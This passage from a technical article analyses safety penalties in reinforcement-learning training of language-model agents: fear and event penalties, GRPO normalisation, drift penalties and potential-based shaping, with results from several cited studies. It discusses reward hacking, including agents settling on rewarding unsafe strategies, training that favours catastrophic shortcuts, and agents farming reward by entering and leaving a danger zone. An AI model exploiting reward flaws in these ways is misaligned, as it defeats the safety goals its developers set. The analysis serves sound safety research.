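The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the only optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to work in control theory from the 2000s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief, which the reward updates.

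A fear penalty replaces R(y) with R(y) − λN(y), where N(y) is the number of zone visits in the attempt. Before renormalization, it therefore multiplies the attempt's probability by

exp(−λN/β)

With β = 0.1, λ = 0.05 and two zone visits, the factor is exp(−1) = 0.37, so the penalty makes the attempt less likely but does not rule it out.

In the next example, half of the reference model's attempts take a shortcut with two zone visits, and the shortcut earns 0.1 more task reward. The table gives the share of attempts that take the shortcut at the optimum:

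| Penalty weight (λ) | No drift penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 88% | 55% |
| 0.05 | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0% | under 0.1% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 0% | under 0.1% | 5% |

Without a drift penalty, the optimal policy switches completely at λ = 0.05. Adding the penalty makes the change gradual, though a smaller β makes it steeper.

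The drift penalty also makes the optimal policy choose compromises some of the time. In the route example without the drift penalty, the middle route, with a task return of 10.5 and one zone visit, was not optimal at any danger penalty weight λ. With β = 1 and a reference model that picks each route equally often, the optimal policy takes the middle route 30% of the time at λ = 2/3.

The drawback is that danger never disappears. Suppose 10% of the reference model's attempts enter the danger zone and all attempts earn the same task reward. Reducing that share to one in a million requires a total penalty of 11.6β per dangerous attempt. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.16, more than a typical reward of 1 for completing the task.

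Random tool results require a different calculation, because the model can choose an action but not its outcome. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a step-by-step version of the optimum, in which the exponential factor applies to the value of each choice. If an action has a 10% chance of catastrophe, the event penalty is 1 and β is 0.1, the average penalty is 0.1 and the action's factor is 0.37. The formula for whole attempts would reduce the action's probability by only about 10%, because it treats the outcome as something the model can choose.

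These are mathematical results about a fully trained model. Real training runs usually stop earlier.

### Why a potential cancels in group comparison

Without discounting, a potential that ends at 0 adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the total reward of every attempt at a prompt. Subtracting the group's average removes this constant, so the advantages are the same as they would be without shaping.

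A danger potential therefore cannot speed up learning when the trainer compares only whole attempts. The constant also cancels in Z, so the potential does not change the optimum under a drift penalty. Both conclusions follow from algebra alone.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reasoning-quality score as a potential and keeps its value at the end of the answer. The total shaping reward for an attempt is then the score of the finished answer, so mistakes in the score do not cancel. This is an ordinary added reward, which the usual invariance theorem does not cover.

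Group comparison can also magnify a small mistake. For example, discounting only the potential adds a bonus of 0.01λ per zone visit. If all eight attempts in a group succeed and only one visits the zone, dividing by the standard deviation turns this bonus into the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

### What division does to the penalty weight

Now take an ordinary fear penalty and a group of eight successful attempts, one of which crosses the danger zone and loses p = λN. The group's average falls by p/8, and its standard deviation is 0.33p. The dangerous attempt has an advantage of −0.875p/0.33p = −2.65, and each of the others has +0.38. The penalty's size cancels, so the result is the same for any positive λ. (GRPO programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation, which matters only when the penalty is extremely small.)

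In other groups, the same penalty can have a much weaker effect. The table assumes a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Group of eight | Dangerous attempt's advantage, penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed, one crosses the zone | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| Four succeed, one of them crosses | +0.84 | +0.13 |
| One succeeds, by crossing | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| All succeed and cross equally often | 0 | 0 |

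Training strongly reinforces a dangerous success when success is rare, but strongly discourages one when success is common. A fixed penalty therefore has more influence as the model gets better at the task. This resembles the rising weight in intrinsic fear, except that the designer does not control the schedule.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the drift penalty in groups with similar rewards. If a group's rewards have standard deviation σ, the update is proportional to the one you would get with undivided rewards and a drift strength of βσ. For the first group in the table and a penalty of 0.1, σ is 0.033, so a β of 0.1 acts like 0.0033. The optimum formula with the original β therefore doesn't describe GRPO exactly, and preferences can shift much more sharply than the formula predicts.

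Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyzed this distortion in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. To correct it, they normalize the task reward and each safety cost separately before combining them, so the weight matters again in both groups. In the all-success group, the task reward does not vary and contributes nothing, while the dangerous attempt gets −2.65λ from the safety cost. In the group with four successes, a dangerous success gets 1 − 2.65λ.

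The remedy still discards information about the size of a cost. If one attempt visits the zone once and the others never do, its normalized cost is the same as if it had visited ten times. Girgis and colleagues do not claim to preserve the original trade-off exactly. They tested the remedy in a grid world with lava, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, and found that the trained policies kept to their limits better and performed the tasks at least as well.

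*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trained clinical agents with a safety weight that rises whenever the agents miss too many cases that need escalation. The researchers capped the weight at 6 because it could otherwise grow large enough to destabilize training. They acknowledge that, with the cap, the method cannot guarantee the chosen safety level.

The penalty also provides no signal if every attempt is equally dangerous, as the last row of the table shows. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a related problem in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on text versions of small safety tasks. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. More precise credit assignment and encouragement to explore did not solve the problem. The rewards left out the safety objective, so the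 experiment did not test a fear penalty, but a penalty cannot favor a safe strategy that the model never tries.

### Why event penalties rarely act

A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt appears in 0.8% of groups of eight attempts, since 1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.008. With 256 prompts per update, about two groups contain a catastrophe, and the event penalty has no effect on the others.

Raising the event penalty cannot make up for this rarity. No advantage in a group of eight can be below −√7, or about −2.65, however large the penalty is. If one attempt incurs a huge penalty, the other seven all get about +0.38 whether they succeed or fail, so the group provides almost no training signal about the task.

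This can make training favor the wrong behavior. Suppose a safe attempt earns 1 and a shortcut earns 1.1, but the shortcut causes a catastrophe one time in 1,000. With a penalty of 1,000 per catastrophe, the shortcut's expected reward is only 0.1, so the safe attempt is better. But if four of the eight attempts in each group take the shortcut, 99.6% of groups contain no catastrophe, and in those the shortcut has an advantage of +1. In the remaining groups, its average advantage is about −0.4. The shortcut's average advantage across all groups is therefore about +0.99, and training makes the shortcut more likely.

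If the trainer subtracted the group's average without dividing, the penalty would keep its full size and the average update would favor the safe option, but the updates would have the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found with large, rare penalties. A fear penalty avoids both problems if the danger model detects the shortcut. Any penalty above 0.1 gives the shortcut an advantage of −1 and the safe option +1 in every group without a catastrophe. This comparison is a calculation that the studies of agents below did not test.

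### Safety penalties in tool-using agents

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained language models that answer questions using a search engine. They had found that searching made models more likely to give harmful answers, especially after an unsafe query, so their reward includes a small term for each query and a larger one for the final answer.

On potentially harmful prompts, the agent earns 0.5 to 2 points for a safe final answer, depending on how helpful it is, and loses 0.75 for an unsafe one. It also loses 0.0175 points if its first search query is unsafe and earns 0.005 if that query is safe, and later queries count slightly less. The query term is a fear penalty with a small bonus for safe searching. On ordinary questions, the agent earns reward only for correct answers.

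The main experiments used PPO, an algorithm that estimates advantages with a separate value network, and a drift strength of 0.01. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The first three rows give the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts, and the last three give accuracy on ordinary questions:

| Test | Accuracy reward only | With final-answer safety reward | With query term too |
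|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | 32.4% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| WildTeaming | 87.3% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| TriviaQA | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| HotpotQA | 38.3% | 37.7% | 39.8% |
| Bamboogle | 38.7% | 37.3% | 40.8% |

The final-answer reward brought most of the improvement, and the query term removed most of the remaining harm on the first two sets. Blocking unsafe queries without further training barely helped, leaving 30.5% of answers on the first set harmful. GRPO produced results similar to PPO's but was less stable, so the researchers raised the drift strength to 0.05. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the WildTeaming prompts.

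This is good evidence that penalizing a warning sign can improve safety beyond what a penalty on the harm itself achieves. The evidence on lost task return is weaker, because the safety terms did not apply to ordinary questions. Safe answers became more helpful on two sets of harmful prompts and less helpful on WildTeaming. The same judge model supplied the safety labels for both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect how that judge labels answers.

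The query term's effect on how often the agent searched depended on the helpfulness reward. With that reward, adding the term lowered the share of prompts in the first set for which the agent searched from 41.9% to 21.8%. Without it, agents were trained only to give safe answers and mostly stopped searching, and adding the term raised the share from 15.3% to 31.9%.

Under the optimum formula, one unsafe query should multiply an attempt's probability by exp(−1.75), or 0.17, and an unsafe final answer should be practically impossible. The trained agents still gave some unsafe answers, so a real model can be far from the formula after 300 training steps and on new prompts. Zhan and colleagues varied the weight of the query term. Every positive value they tried reduced harm, and the exact value made little difference. They did not vary the drift strength to test the ratio λ/β.

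Other studies also reward safety before the final answer. *RUBAS* (2026) scores an agent's choice of tools, tool inputs, response and helpfulness. It reports better safety on several benchmarks without a loss in task performance. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge to compare whole attempts, so refusing early can score higher than stopping late. An event penalty is the same for both if neither causes harm.

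*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained chat models with GRPO, using a judge's estimated probability of harm as the reward. In two Llama runs, this reduced the attack success rate to 4.0% and 15.3%. Converting the probability into a yes-or-no label weakened the effect, probably because responses in a group often get the same label, which leaves no training signal, while their probabilities usually differ. All 15 saved versions of the Llama model lost to the original in a test of general helpfulness, until training also rewarded helpfulness on harmless prompts. These models answered single messages and used no tools.

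### Potentials for step-by-step credit

A potential can help a language model when training evaluates each step separately. Recent studies have tested this with potentials that measure progress toward a correct answer rather than danger.

In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with potential-based shaping, where the potential is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. A search that makes the correct answer more likely earns an immediate reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question sets was 41.7%, compared with 37.3% for PPO without shaping and 28.5% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 33.6%, 30.2% and 30.9%.

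The proof sets the final potential to 0 and does not discount. Shaping then changes the return of every token in a turn by an amount already fixed when the turn begins. A perfect value network would subtract this amount out, so the benefit must come from helping an imperfect network learn. The frozen copy also needs occasional updates, which change the potential, a problem *Length Value Model* (2026) also warns about.

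*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials within group comparison. When several attempts reach the same observation, its potential is their average return from that point on. The method credits each action with the change in potential and compares that credit with the credit for other actions taken at the same observation. In one household task, opening the right cabinet earned more credit than an ineffective move, even though both attempts failed. Comparing whole attempts would have assigned the same blame to every action in both attempts.

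They tested the parts of the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form:

| What training compares | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts (GRPO) | 72.8% | 70.1% |
| Whole attempts, plus changes in potential | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| Returns from the same observation | 89.7% | 83.7% |
| Returns from the same observation, plus changes in potential | 93.0% | 88.7% |

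The potential helped in both cases, but judging steps separately mattered more. On new tasks, a rival method without potentials reached 90.2%. Zheng and colleagues do not claim policy invariance. They divide the changes in potential by a different standard deviation at each observation, so the changes no longer cancel over an attempt.

*TRACE* (2026) does not divide its turn credits. Its one-step credits add up to the difference between the first and last values, so an agent gains nothing by adding useless turns. The full method also passes credit back over several turns, which makes feedback faster but means the credits no longer add up exactly to that difference.

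Leaving out some of the changes in potential creates a different problem. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model that edits images with code for the change in its answer's correctness between the start and end of its tool use. The method reached an average accuracy of 68.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the next-best visual agent. But the reward for change gives no credit for a correct answer before the tool call, so an attempt that starts wrong and ends right scores higher on it than one that is right throughout. A separate reward for the final answer counteracts this. A danger term with the same gap would reward an agent for leaving the danger zone without penalizing it for entering, so the agent could gain reward by repeatedly going in and out.
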